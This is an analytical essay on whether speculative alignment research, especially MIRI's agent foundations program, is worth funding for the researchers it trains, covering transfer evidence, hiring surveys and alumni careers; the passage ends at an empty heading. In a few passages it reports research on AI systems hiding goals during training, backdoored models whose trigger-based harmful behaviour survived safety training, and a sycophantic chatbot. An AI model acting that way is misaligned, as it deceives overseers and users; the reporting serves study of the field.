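# Do speculative AI alignment programs pay off by training researchers?

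## The claim and what it would take to show it

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system act according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses roughly this definition and describes the field as largely theoretical until about 2014 and increasingly experimental since. Empirical alignment research runs experiments on existing AI models. It includes much of interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, and much of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do so that people can judge its risks. AI governance, a neighbouring field, deals with the laws, institutions and company rules that apply to AI.

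Agent foundations is theoretical research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust their successors, largely without experiments on current AI systems. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. For years the main employer in the area was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A MIRI employee discussing *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) wrote that the institute wants to be free to try unusual projects that "each have a small chance of working out". That is close to a definition of a speculative program, whose supporters accept that it will probably miss its main goal but think success would be very valuable.

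Defenders of such programs also argue that, even if the research fails, the programs train people, some of whom later do useful work in interpretability, evaluations or governance. That later work is the training byproduct, separate from the program's own research results. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has worked in the area, gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8 out of 10 for educational value in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He called the scores entirely subjective.

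### An example: trusting a successor

One central problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the technical agenda that set out MIRI's program, is how an AI system that designs a smarter successor can establish that the successor will behave well. The parent can't check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter in any way that mattered. The parent therefore has to rely on general grounds. The obvious argument is that the parent's reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too.

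In formal logic that argument fails. Suppose the parent reasons in a formal system T, strong enough to do arithmetic, and the successor acts only when it can prove in T that an action is safe. To approve the successor, the parent must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". If □P means "T proves P", the parent needs T to prove □P → P for every P that might come up. But the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P. If T proves □P → P for every P, it therefore proves every P, including the false ones, and is inconsistent. The parent could trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would be weaker than the one before it.

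Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Letting agents trust their future selves without justification does not get around it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, such agents tend to stay consistent but can put a task off forever, since a later self can always do it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle once an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

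Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why they think this helps with real machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but later programmers could use his description to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for general intelligence before anyone built it.

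The daily work looks like mathematics. Alex Altair, who does it, writes in *Agent foundations* that he reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to formulate and prove theorems. He finds it hard even to see how an experiment would be relevant. Somebody who does this for three years has certainly practised some skills, but it is much less clear whether an interpretability team needs them.

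### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build advanced AI, but within a few years its main concern was safety. It put much of its early effort into public outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In April 2013, by then under its present name, the institute announced that it would do less outreach and put mathematical research first (MIRI, 2013). One reason was that any mathematician with the right background can understand a clearly stated problem, whether or not they think it matters to the world. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute released about as much technical research that year as in all earlier years together.

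The 2013 plan also shows that MIRI intended to train people for its own mathematical agenda. It proposed visiting fellowships and small workshops, each with four to eight participants and a cost of about $5,000, as the best way to get "up to speed" on that agenda. MIRI put off hiring until it knew more about how to produce such research efficiently. Nothing in the plan concerns preparing people for work elsewhere, so if alumni later turned out to be good at evaluations or policy, that was a byproduct.

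The technical agenda followed in 2014. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, and in 2017 it began a further line of work, mostly unpublished, to find a way to build AI that did not rely on present training methods. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the 2017 project had "largely failed". Some of the project's staff left for other work. A former MIRI employee may therefore not have worked on agent foundations, and counting every former employee as an alumnus of that program would credit it with researchers from the others.

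The institute's expenses had also grown since 2015, when they were $1.65 million. MIRI (2025) reports that they ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, peaking in 2020, when the team was at its largest.

In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and communications. Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, explained that the leadership had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. At the end of June the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered redirecting the team to other work, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against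 both. Meanwhile, MIRI advertised for people to join its new technical governance team. This is weak evidence that people do not automatically switch from one kind of safety work to another, though the researchers may simply have wanted to keep their subject.

The team did not immediately find a new home. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a person trying to arrange one reported that AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members and received little. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research at the end of 2025, but most of its visible output is now outside that research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six papers by the governance team for a single workshop and introduces a news channel about AI.

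### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak form of the training claim is that some alumni of speculative programs do useful work. One good example is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone disputes it. But it is little evidence that the programs' training helped, because any institution that admits able people will have some alumni who do useful work.

The strong form of the claim is that the program caused the useful work and that no cheaper route would have produced it. Whether the program caused the work depends on what the same people would have done without it. An additional researcher is someone who does useful safety work and would not have done it without the program. Only additional researchers count in the program's favor, along with any improvement in the work of people who would have entered the field anyway.

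An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a program spends $10 million over five years, and ten of its twenty participants go on to useful safety work. That looks like $1 million per useful researcher. But if seven of the ten would have entered the field anyway, the program has produced only three additional researchers, at about $3.3 million each. If two of those seven would also have started empirical work three years earlier had they not spent the time on theorems, the field has lost six researcher-years of empirical work, a loss that a list of alumni would not show.

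A program can cause the good outcome and still fail the second half of the strong claim. MIRI once ran a cheaper alternative. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it $150,000 for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety over three to six months. If a stipend like that would have brought the same person to the same job, a funder who wants trained researchers should fund stipends instead.

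### Four ways to help a career

A program can draw people into the field. A mathematician might encounter the Löbian obstacle, like the puzzle, and come to care about why it was posed. MIRI had an early encouraging sign of such interest when Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online. But interest like this is easy to attract, so a better measure is how many of those interested changed jobs. If a program works by recruiting people, its alumni will have had other plans when they arrived, and similar people who never encountered it will mostly still be following those plans. A weekend workshop might recruit people as well as a year's employment would.

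A program's alumni can also do well because it admitted able and motivated people, not because of anything it taught them. If this selection effect explains their success, their records before entry would predict it, and applicants who narrowly missed a place would do about as well as those who narrowly got one. Selection is useful to an employer who has no other way to judge a candidate, but several years of salary is a very expensive way to provide it.

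Teaching would produce different evidence. People would leave able to do things that they could not do on arrival and that comparable outsiders still cannot do, and they would gain more from a longer stay, at least up to a point. The training byproduct also requires transfer, which means using a skill learned in one kind of work in another. A researcher may become excellent at self-reference in formal logic and use none of that skill in a job testing language models, so a test of teaching has to measure performance in the later job.

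Alumni could also succeed because of contacts and credentials. They hear of openings early and have colleagues who will vouch for them. If this were the reason, their first jobs would cluster at organisations where former colleagues already worked, and their advantage would be large in hiring but small when their work was judged anonymously. Such help benefits the alumni, but it may do nothing for the field if an equally good outsider would otherwise have got the job.

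Suppose a program lists a dozen former researchers who now have good jobs at AI companies and government institutes. Any of the four mechanisms, or some mixture of them, could have produced that list, and so could chance if enough people passed through the program. The list also omits the two groups needed for a comparison, the alumni who drifted away and the applicants the program turned down. A commenter on Altair's essay makes a similar complaint about mathematics, that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and never hear of the rest. Another commenter replies that most experiments come to nothing too, so forgotten failures cannot count against theory in particular. That reply is fair, and it applies to training as well, since an empirical program's list of successful alumni is open to the same doubts.

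People passed through MIRI in many ways. A 2019 grant from Open Philanthropy alone was to support summer fellows, workshops for computer scientists and internships, as well as permanent researchers. Comparing long stays with short ones would partly measure selection, because an institute keeps the people it thinks best, and those who stay are the ones the subject suits. The team's departure in 2024 doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because its members had already been trained, and they need to be compared with people who never were. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, or from awarding places by lottery, with a record, made before the decision, of what every applicant planned to do.

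### When the claim decides the matter

Write p for the chance that a program's research reaches its goal, V for what that would be worth, and B for the value of its training byproduct, properly counted. A funder is comparing it with some other program of the same cost, whose corresponding values are p′, V′ and B′. The first is the better buy when

pV + B > p′V′ + B′.

Someone who thinks that V is enormous and p not too tiny can justify the research by pV alone and treat the training as a bonus. For someone who thinks pV is less than p′V′, the case depends on whether B exceeds B′ by enough to make up the difference. Open Philanthropy was near that position in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 despite what its review called "strong reservations" about the research, and named a larger supply of safety researchers among its reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky have since lowered their estimate of what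 agent foundations can deliver in time, so anyone who shares their view and still wants to defend the spending has to rely more on B.

B′ is the easiest term to overlook. Defenders of a speculative program point to the people it trained without considering whom the same money would otherwise have trained. A team running interpretability experiments, for example, also trains people, and does so in the work they are later supposed to do.

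## What speculative research is said to teach, and whether the skill transfers

A speculative program's value as training depends on what it teaches people that running experiments would not. Critch gave an unusually explicit answer in November 2020, when he assigned each of ten areas of AI research two scores out of ten, one for how much new work in the area would help existential safety and one for how much the area teaches. He uses "existential safety" to mean keeping AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

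| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (AI systems learning by trial and error alongside each other) | 2 | 6 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with conditions unlike those in training) | 1 | 4 |
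| Preference learning | 1 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

The education and helpfulness scores are almost unrelated (the correlation is about 0.1), so an area can teach a good deal while its results help very little, as the training claim requires. But agent foundations has the highest education score by only one point. Compared with it, computational social choice scores one point lower for education and four higher for helpfulness, and interpretability scores two lower and five higher. Taken at face value, the scores probably favor training people in one of those two areas. Critch himself called interpretability a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move" for new AI researchers.

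### What the score measures

Critch defines educational value as how much more effective a researcher who already cares about existential safety might become by learning about an area or contributing to it. This leaves out people who are drawn to the field by the mathematics. It also counts reading as well as research, so a score of 8 might justify a good reading list but not three years' salary. Critch also distinguishes existential safety from alignment, and thought alignment research was generally unhelpful to existential safety because it would speed up the release of powerful systems. A researcher could gain a lot by his measure without getting any better at building an evaluation.

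He rated agent foundations highest because he thinks it is best at questioning assumptions about safety that may be false. He regards agents and their decisions as the building blocks of society, and he expects AI to add a very large number of both. Suppose people delegate a task to an AI system a million times, and each time the chance of avoiding catastrophe is p. If the occasions are independent, the chance that all of them go well is p^1,000,000, which reaches even 55% only if p is about 0.9999994. A thousand trouble-free trials in a controlled setting fall far short of establishing such a figure, especially if the setting then changes. Someone who understands this will interpret safety test results more cautiously.

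He based other areas' scores on what researchers learn from experiments. He thinks multi-agent reinforcement learning lets researchers see directly how hard it is to make several AI systems behave well together. Human-robot interaction research makes them deal with situations too complicated for the people involved to model consciously.

Critch had ties to the subject he ranked first. *Andrew Critch*, a short biography from MATS, a mentorship program for new AI safety researchers, lists him as a former research fellow at MIRI. He worked there from 2015 to 2017, and he wrote or co-wrote two of the nine papers he offered as good examples of agent foundations, flagging the conflict of interest both times. He already had a doctorate in algebraic geometry when he arrived at MIRI, so he is well placed to say what the subject teaches a trained mathematician, but he can't know what he would have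 learned elsewhere in those two years.

The comments on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* mostly don't discuss its educational scores. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah disputed the low helpfulness scores for robustness and preference learning, and Daniel Filan objected that public demands for regulation, which Critch wanted researchers to anticipate, are often unjust. But in defending his score of 1 for the helpfulness of robustness research, Critch told Christiano that the area was "of high educational value", though he had scored it 4 and called its value moderate. The inconsistency is small, but only two points separate the top five areas, so small inconsistencies in scoring could change their order. Another commenter, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, liked the idea of an educational score and recommended reading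 well outside computer science, about how other dangerous industries had handled safety or failed to.

### A stock of people ready for language models

Another argument for the byproduct is that people with the right background were available when the field needed them. On this account, conceptual work before about 2016 established that AI safety mattered and clarified what people could usefully do. From then until 2021, the people behind that work and their keenest supporters built organisations, skills and contacts, even though much of the research had little direct use. When AI drew wide attention from 2022 on, the field could quickly move people who already understood the problem into useful jobs.

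A reserve of theorists like this is worth having if the need for them arrives faster than people can learn the work. After interviewing safety organisations in early 2024, MATS concluded that a capable engineer from outside the field might need six months or more to become useful at safety experiments. A reserve might save that much time, but less if the theorists have to learn engineering first. Devising new research directions takes much longer to learn, and MATS thought it nearly impossible to hire outsiders who could do it, so the argument for a reserve is strongest for the few people with that skill.

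However, the examples usually given for this argument do not support speculative research. Those for 2016 to 2021 are Open Philanthropy's AI grants, the conferences and university groups of the effective altruism movement, an introductory course on AI safety, MATS, a policy research centre in Washington, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Those for the years after 2022 are further calls for grant proposals, MATS again, two more course providers, the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a series of events. Nine of these twelve entries are funding or field-building (recruiting, teaching or connecting people). MIRI is not on the list, and of the three entries that do research, only the Berkeley centre comes near to speculative theory, though much of its work has been on how machines can learn what people want.

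Speculative research contributed arguments in the years before 2016, not trained staff, and a reader could have learned from those arguments without working on them. Even the recruiting success is open to dispute, since one sceptic put the alignment community at well under a thousand people worldwide.

### Feedback, code and committees

People generally learn faster when they soon find out whether they were right. *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much in judging it. Agent foundations fits that definition only partly. A colleague can check a proof, so a researcher who claims to have got round the Löbian obstacle will soon learn whether the argument is valid, but nobody can yet check whether the obstacle would affect any machine that people will actually build. A theorist may therefore spend years getting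 quick feedback on proofs and almost none on the choice of problem. A good mentor can make up for some of this, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's progress with that of an unsupervised graduate student.

Experiments can mislead people too. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that feedback is probably tighter in machine learning than in most fields, because researchers can easily try a method on many benchmarks. It also gives cases where metrics misled developers, such as the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and it concludes that the only final measure of a technique is whether other people still use it in the long run. Some defenders of theory go further and say that quick feedback draws researchers to whatever is easy to measure. That may well be a fault in how the field chooses its topics, but it's a weaker argument about training, because someone who can run and interpret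 an experiment is still free to apply that skill to a harder question.

Theoretical work also gives no practice in many skills, such as finding a bug in somebody else's training code or noticing halfway through an experiment that it is measuring the wrong thing. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and those from technical organisations said that candidates often could not find their way around a large production codebase or pick up unfamiliar infrastructure quickly. AI companies give many of the jobs that involve putting safety methods into products to engineers they already employ, and outsiders have almost no way to practise that work.

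Governance employers told MATS that they wanted people with direct experience of government. They said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people get it from internships and mentors inside institutions. MATS spoke to fewer governance organisations, so this finding is less secure, but three years of mathematical logic seems unlikely to teach someone how government works. Working on an interpretability team wouldn't teach it either, so the speculative program is at no special disadvantage here.

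### What psychologists know about transfer

A defender could answer that working on difficult theory makes people better thinkers in general. Psychologists have studied such claims for more than a century, usually about Latin, chess or music. They call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a similar task and far transfer when it carries over to a very different one.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by it. They classify transfer by what the person learned (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for example) and by whether the person has to recall it and recognise that it applies or only has to carry it out. They also consider how much the new setting differs from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and mode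 (such as writing or speaking). A theorist who moves to testing language models takes on a very different subject, though the purpose and even the colleagues may be the same. But the theorist will have to recognise which old idea fits the new problem without being told.

That last condition is hard to meet. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), people read about a general who splits his army into small groups that converge on a fortress from several roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The doctor can likewise send weak rays from several directions. Most people found this solution once the experimenters told them the story was relevant, but far fewer made the connection unprompted.

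*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, 2017) reviewed trials of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises. The benefits to general ability or schoolwork were small, and they shrank towards zero in trials where the comparison group also did something new and engaging. The trials suggest that chess players and musicians tend to score higher than other people on tests of mental ability mostly because able people take up chess and music. The same selection effect could explain the careers of former theorists. Sala and colleagues (2019) later pooled many earlier meta-analyses and found that far transfer, the carryover of training to unrelated skills, was about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

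These trials are a poor match for several years of full-time research by adults, since they mostly lasted weeks or months, many of the subjects were children, and the outcomes were school marks or intelligence tests. A closer comparison is *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett, which tested students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. After two years, the psychology students had become much better at applying statistical and methodological rules to everyday problems. The medical students had improved somewhat, and the law and chemistry students hardly at all. Long training can evidently change how people reason outside their subject, at least when they constantly practice that kind of reasoning within it. Psychologists regularly work with noisy data and uncertain causes, as do people who run evaluations, but agent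 foundations researchers mostly don't. If the pattern holds for AI, a few years of experiments should prepare people for evaluations better than a few years of agent foundations research.

### Knowledge of the problem

Defenders can make a stronger case by arguing that knowledge of the alignment problem carries over, rather than general ability. This wouldn't require what psychologists call far transfer, because a person who moves from theory to experiments is still working on the same problem. Somebody with this knowledge can explain step by step how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, guess what an experienced researcher would say about a new question, and notice where their own view relies on other people's word.

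Critch, for example, thinks the most important use of interpretability may be to let rival companies and countries cooperate, because each could see what the other's AI systems were doing. Part of his evidence comes from agent foundations. In game theory, "translucent" players, who can partly see each other's intentions, can cooperate in situations where they otherwise could not. Critch's own work on a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources gives a condition under which programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate. Knowing these results gives a researcher a reason to study interpretability and some idea of which properties of a system would be worth exposing, both of which a good engineer might lack.

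Defenders often add that theorists were worrying about deceptive AI and Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it) years before anyone could run experiments on either. Much interpretability research now aims to detect deception. One objection is that this early work was conceptual, not mathematical, so it would be weak evidence for the value of proving theorems. Defenders reply that the same people did both as part of the same effort. That may be true, but it's then unclear how much of the benefit came from the mathematics, which takes up most of the time.

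Knowledge is also easier to pass on than skill. Anyone can read *Embedded Agency* in a weekend, and a seminar such as the one AFFINE runs might convey most of what a future evaluator needs from it. The case for a long stay therefore depends on the important part being tacit. The 2024 interviews offer some support for this. MATS concluded from them that the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time reasoning about it, preferably in argument with a varied group of experienced people. Speculative programs provide that time, but nothing in the interviews shows that they provide it better than an empirical team whose members also argue about the problem over lunch. A direct test would be to give the same flawed evaluation to former theorists and equally experienced empirical researchers, then have judges compare the faults each group finds, without knowing which group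 is which.

### What safety teams hire for

In 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy specialists, and sorted the people those interviewed wanted into three types. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly within a direction that someone else has usually set. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

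The AI companies wanted Iterators most, and so did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Those with ten to thirty wanted Amplifiers most. Hardly anyone was looking for more Connectors, because a small organisation usually forms around one founder's idea and has little need for a second person with a different idea. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few established directions to many new speculative ones. But many applicants to MATS and similar programs hoped to be Connectors. Agent foundations researchers resemble Connectors more than Iterators or Amplifiers, though most Connectors, as MATS uses the word, can also design and run an experiment.

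Critics of these findings said that newcomers should not assume that current vacancies show what alignment requires, particularly when many experts doubted that their own plans would work. MATS replied that it was describing the job market, not endorsing it, and changed the title of its report. The criticism is reasonable, but it is awkward for anyone who defends a speculative program on the grounds that it trains researchers. That defence relies on alumni being useful to interpretability and evaluations teams, and those teams had said which kinds of people they found useful.

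By late 2025, organisations were mainly short of senior people. According to MATS, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations with money to spend still turn away promising candidates and hire those who need little supervision. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they respect, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Contacts may therefore explain some of the jobs that former MIRI researchers get.

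Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This favours long speculative programs, since several years of choosing one's own problems in agent foundations would at least show independence. But other employers asked for trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Either way, a long program helps employers identify ability more than it helps researchers acquire it.

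### When AI writes the code and the proofs

AI is changing which of these skills are scarce. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, reports that demand has begun to shift away from Iterators, partly because coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) reduce the engineering skill needed for AI research. This weakens the complaint that theorists can't code, because a theorist with a good idea for an experiment can now ask an agent to build it.

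The employers who spoke to MATS were less sure that this helps beginners. They said experienced engineers get much more out of the same tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while junior engineers tend to accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected demand to fall within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans, and to rise for people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and scope them sensibly. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

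If they are right, demand is shifting towards the skills that speculative programs are said to teach. But taste in choosing experiments may not be the same as taste in choosing definitions, and theorists get little feedback on their choice of problem. Not all of the new demand will be for researchers, either. On the podcast Into AI Safety, about 18 months after the 2024 report, Kidd named Amplifiers as the easiest remaining gain for field-builders, and nobody argues that agent foundations trains managers.

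AI can now also do mathematics. By June 2026 the researcher David Demitri Africa had tentatively estimated that well-defined mathematical work might be automated six to twelve months later than empirical machine learning. He inferred that human researchers would stay essential for longer in theory than in experiments. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and so short a lag would be little help to someone starting several years of training. Proving theorems is the skill that agent foundations exercises most, and AI can increasingly do it. The employers assume in their forecasts that deciding which theorems would matter for safety is harder to automate.

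Those forecasts have no track record yet. When a reader of the MATS update asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, its author replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the types were still sound, and that the AI companies still wanted Iterators but now hoped for ones with exceptional research taste.

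## Where former agent-foundations researchers went

If agent foundations teaches people things that safety teams need, some of its former researchers should by now be working on those teams. A fairer way to check is to start with everyone who was doing the research on some past date, whether or not they became well known, and see where they went. Defenders of the idea usually point to individuals instead, and their best example is Evan Hubinger, who went from MIRI to Anthropic. Such examples would be easy to find even if the research taught nothing useful, because for years MIRI was one of very few places that paid anyone to think about alignment, and many people who are now prominent in the field worked there or with somebody who did.

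### Thirteen researchers in August 2016

In MIRI's 2016 strategy update, Soares named the people who would work on each research problem for the rest of that year. He put six on agent foundations: Benya Fallenstein, Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were to work on MIRI's second agenda, which was closer to mainstream machine learning. Soares and Yudkowsky divided their time between research and writing. That makes thirteen people, excluding Ramana Kumar and Jack Gallagher, whom Soares mentioned only as Benya Fallenstein's partners on a theorem-proving project.

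| Last known work | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Demski, Benya Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Kosoy | 4 |
| Policy and public advocacy | Soares, Yudkowsky | 2 |
| Other AI safety work | Armstrong, Critch | 2 |
| Left AI research | Benson-Tilsen | 1 |
| Interpretability | | 0 |
| Evaluations | | 0 |
| Untraced | Carey, Kaya Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor | 4 |

Some of this information is a few years old. Benya Fallenstein was still doing research at MIRI in spring 2026, but the evidence for Garrabrant and Kosoy dates from about 2024. At that time, Kosoy combined her research with an engineering job. Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI, and Critch went on to write about AI safety more broadly.

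None of the nine traced people went mainly into interpretability or evaluations. Even if all four of the others did, they would make up less than a third of the group. The two people in policy are also weak evidence for the training claim. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so he hardly counts as its trainee. Soares is a better example. He was a software engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI had hired him by the following March, and he became the main author of its technical agenda, then its executive director in June 2015. He is now president of MIRI, which works mainly on policy and communications. MIRI may well have recruited him through the workshop, but he probably learned more about public argument from running MIRI for about eight years than from the mathematics.

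Of the six researchers assigned to agent foundations, four stayed in theory, one left AI research, and one is untraced. The machine-learning agenda lost its researchers quickly. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch all joined during 2015. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, records that by July 2017 LaVictoire and Taylor had left, Critch was on leave, and MIRI had mostly put the agenda aside. So the people with the most practice in agent foundations tended to stay in it. A program that prepared people for empirical teams would presumably have produced the opposite pattern. But people who like mathematics may have wanted to keep doing it, whatever else they could have done.

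A later starting date gives much the same result. MIRI's *Our Team*, a staff page from about 2024, lists five people working on agent foundations: Demski, Benya Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat. Two years later, Fallenstein and Eisenstat were still researchers there, according to MIRI's *Team*. Demski and Garrabrant had become independent theorists, and Benson-Tilsen had moved to human intelligence enhancement. This is a partial check, since four of the five were already in the 2016 group. Staff pages also go out of date, and the 2024 one still described Demski as finishing a doctorate that he had expected to complete by early 2017.

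These numbers are so small that a single career can change the percentages a lot. One outside observer estimated that MIRI averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over a decade. The 2016 list also leaves out everyone MIRI hired later, including Hubinger, so his case and a few others outside the group need a closer look.

### Into the AI companies

Hubinger worked at OpenAI, then spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI, and joined Anthropic as a safety researcher in early 2023. He said at the time that large language models were getting "quite scary" and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He planned to keep doing both theory and experiments, and expected working near current models to make him better at both. He thus expected experiments to help his theory, but he did not mention anything that three years of theory had taught him.

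His later work is stronger evidence of transfer. In 2019 he and several colleagues, including Garrabrant, argued that a trained AI system might pursue a goal of its own and hide it during training. In January 2024 he was the lead author of an Anthropic experiment on a related worry. The team trained language models to behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then applied standard safety training, which often failed to remove the behaviour. He had spent years on a theoretical problem and found a way to test part of it. An engineer who had never thought about the problem might not have run this experiment.

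MIRI's share of the credit is harder to work out. Hubinger wrote the 2019 paper before he became a research fellow, and he had been at an AI company before that. He had also written a paper with Anthropic researchers before he joined them, so they knew his work firsthand. Employers give that kind of familiarity a lot of weight, as earlier sections described. He kept an affiliation with MIRI after leaving, which makes him a sympathetic source, though he said little about the training anyway.

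Jan Leike also went from this kind of mathematics to a senior job at an AI company, but he learned the mathematics at a university. In 2016, as a research student, he worked with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on the grain of truth problem in game theory. In this problem, two players meet repeatedly, and each tries to learn how the other behaves. Each starts with a list of strategies the other might be using and updates the probability of each strategy after every round. This works only if the list includes the other player's real strategy, which is the "grain of truth". But the best reply to a whole list of strategies is usually too complicated to be on that list. If both players reply in the best way, neither player's strategy is on the other's list, and neither is sure to learn what the other is doing.

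The three researchers found a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to those strategies. Their solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would produce a contradiction. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes the result as settling a longstanding open problem.

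A few years later Leike was co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all humans combined. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and then joined Anthropic. His work with MIRI researchers shows that they could produce professional-quality mathematics with outsiders, but not that he needed MIRI, since a conventional research degree had already prepared him to do the mathematics.

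Of these cases, Alex Turner's comes closest to a move from theory into interpretability, and he too trained at a university. As a doctoral student, helped by a 2019 grant, he proved theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power. *People*, the staff list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists him as a research fellow there in 2022 and 2023 and then as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Before joining DeepMind, he turned to experiments. With Lisa Thiergart, whom he was mentoring through MATS, he helped develop activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. It's not obvious what his theorems about idealised agents contributed to this technique for real networks. But his case does show that someone can spend years proving theorems and become good at experiments fairly soon afterwards.

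### Into governance

Peter Barnett's career is the closest to what defenders of the training claim have in mind. He has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago and has published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, he then joined the first MATS cohort and studied reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to do technical alignment research. He now works on its governance team, where he studies what evaluations can and can't establish and how regulators should use them.

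Some of what he learned in alignment research probably helps him. While at MIRI he wrote a report with Jeremy Gillen arguing that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI leads to misalignment and catastrophe by default. Someone who has defended that position will scrutinize a regulation that relies on a model passing a set of tests. But MIRI founded the governance team in February 2024, so he had spent only about fourteen months on technical alignment there, and he had already learned about the subject in two other places. If his knowledge of the problem is what helps him, he gained only part of it at MIRI, and not necessarily from agent foundations.

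Luke Muehlhauser joined MIRI as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. He left in May 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where he later worked on grants for AI governance. People who wrote about his time at MIRI credited him with making it more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Those skills are useful to a grantmaker, but he could have learned them at any small nonprofit. A list of MIRI alumni in governance would include him, even though he managed the mathematicians rather than doing the mathematics himself.

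### Staying in theory, and moving into it

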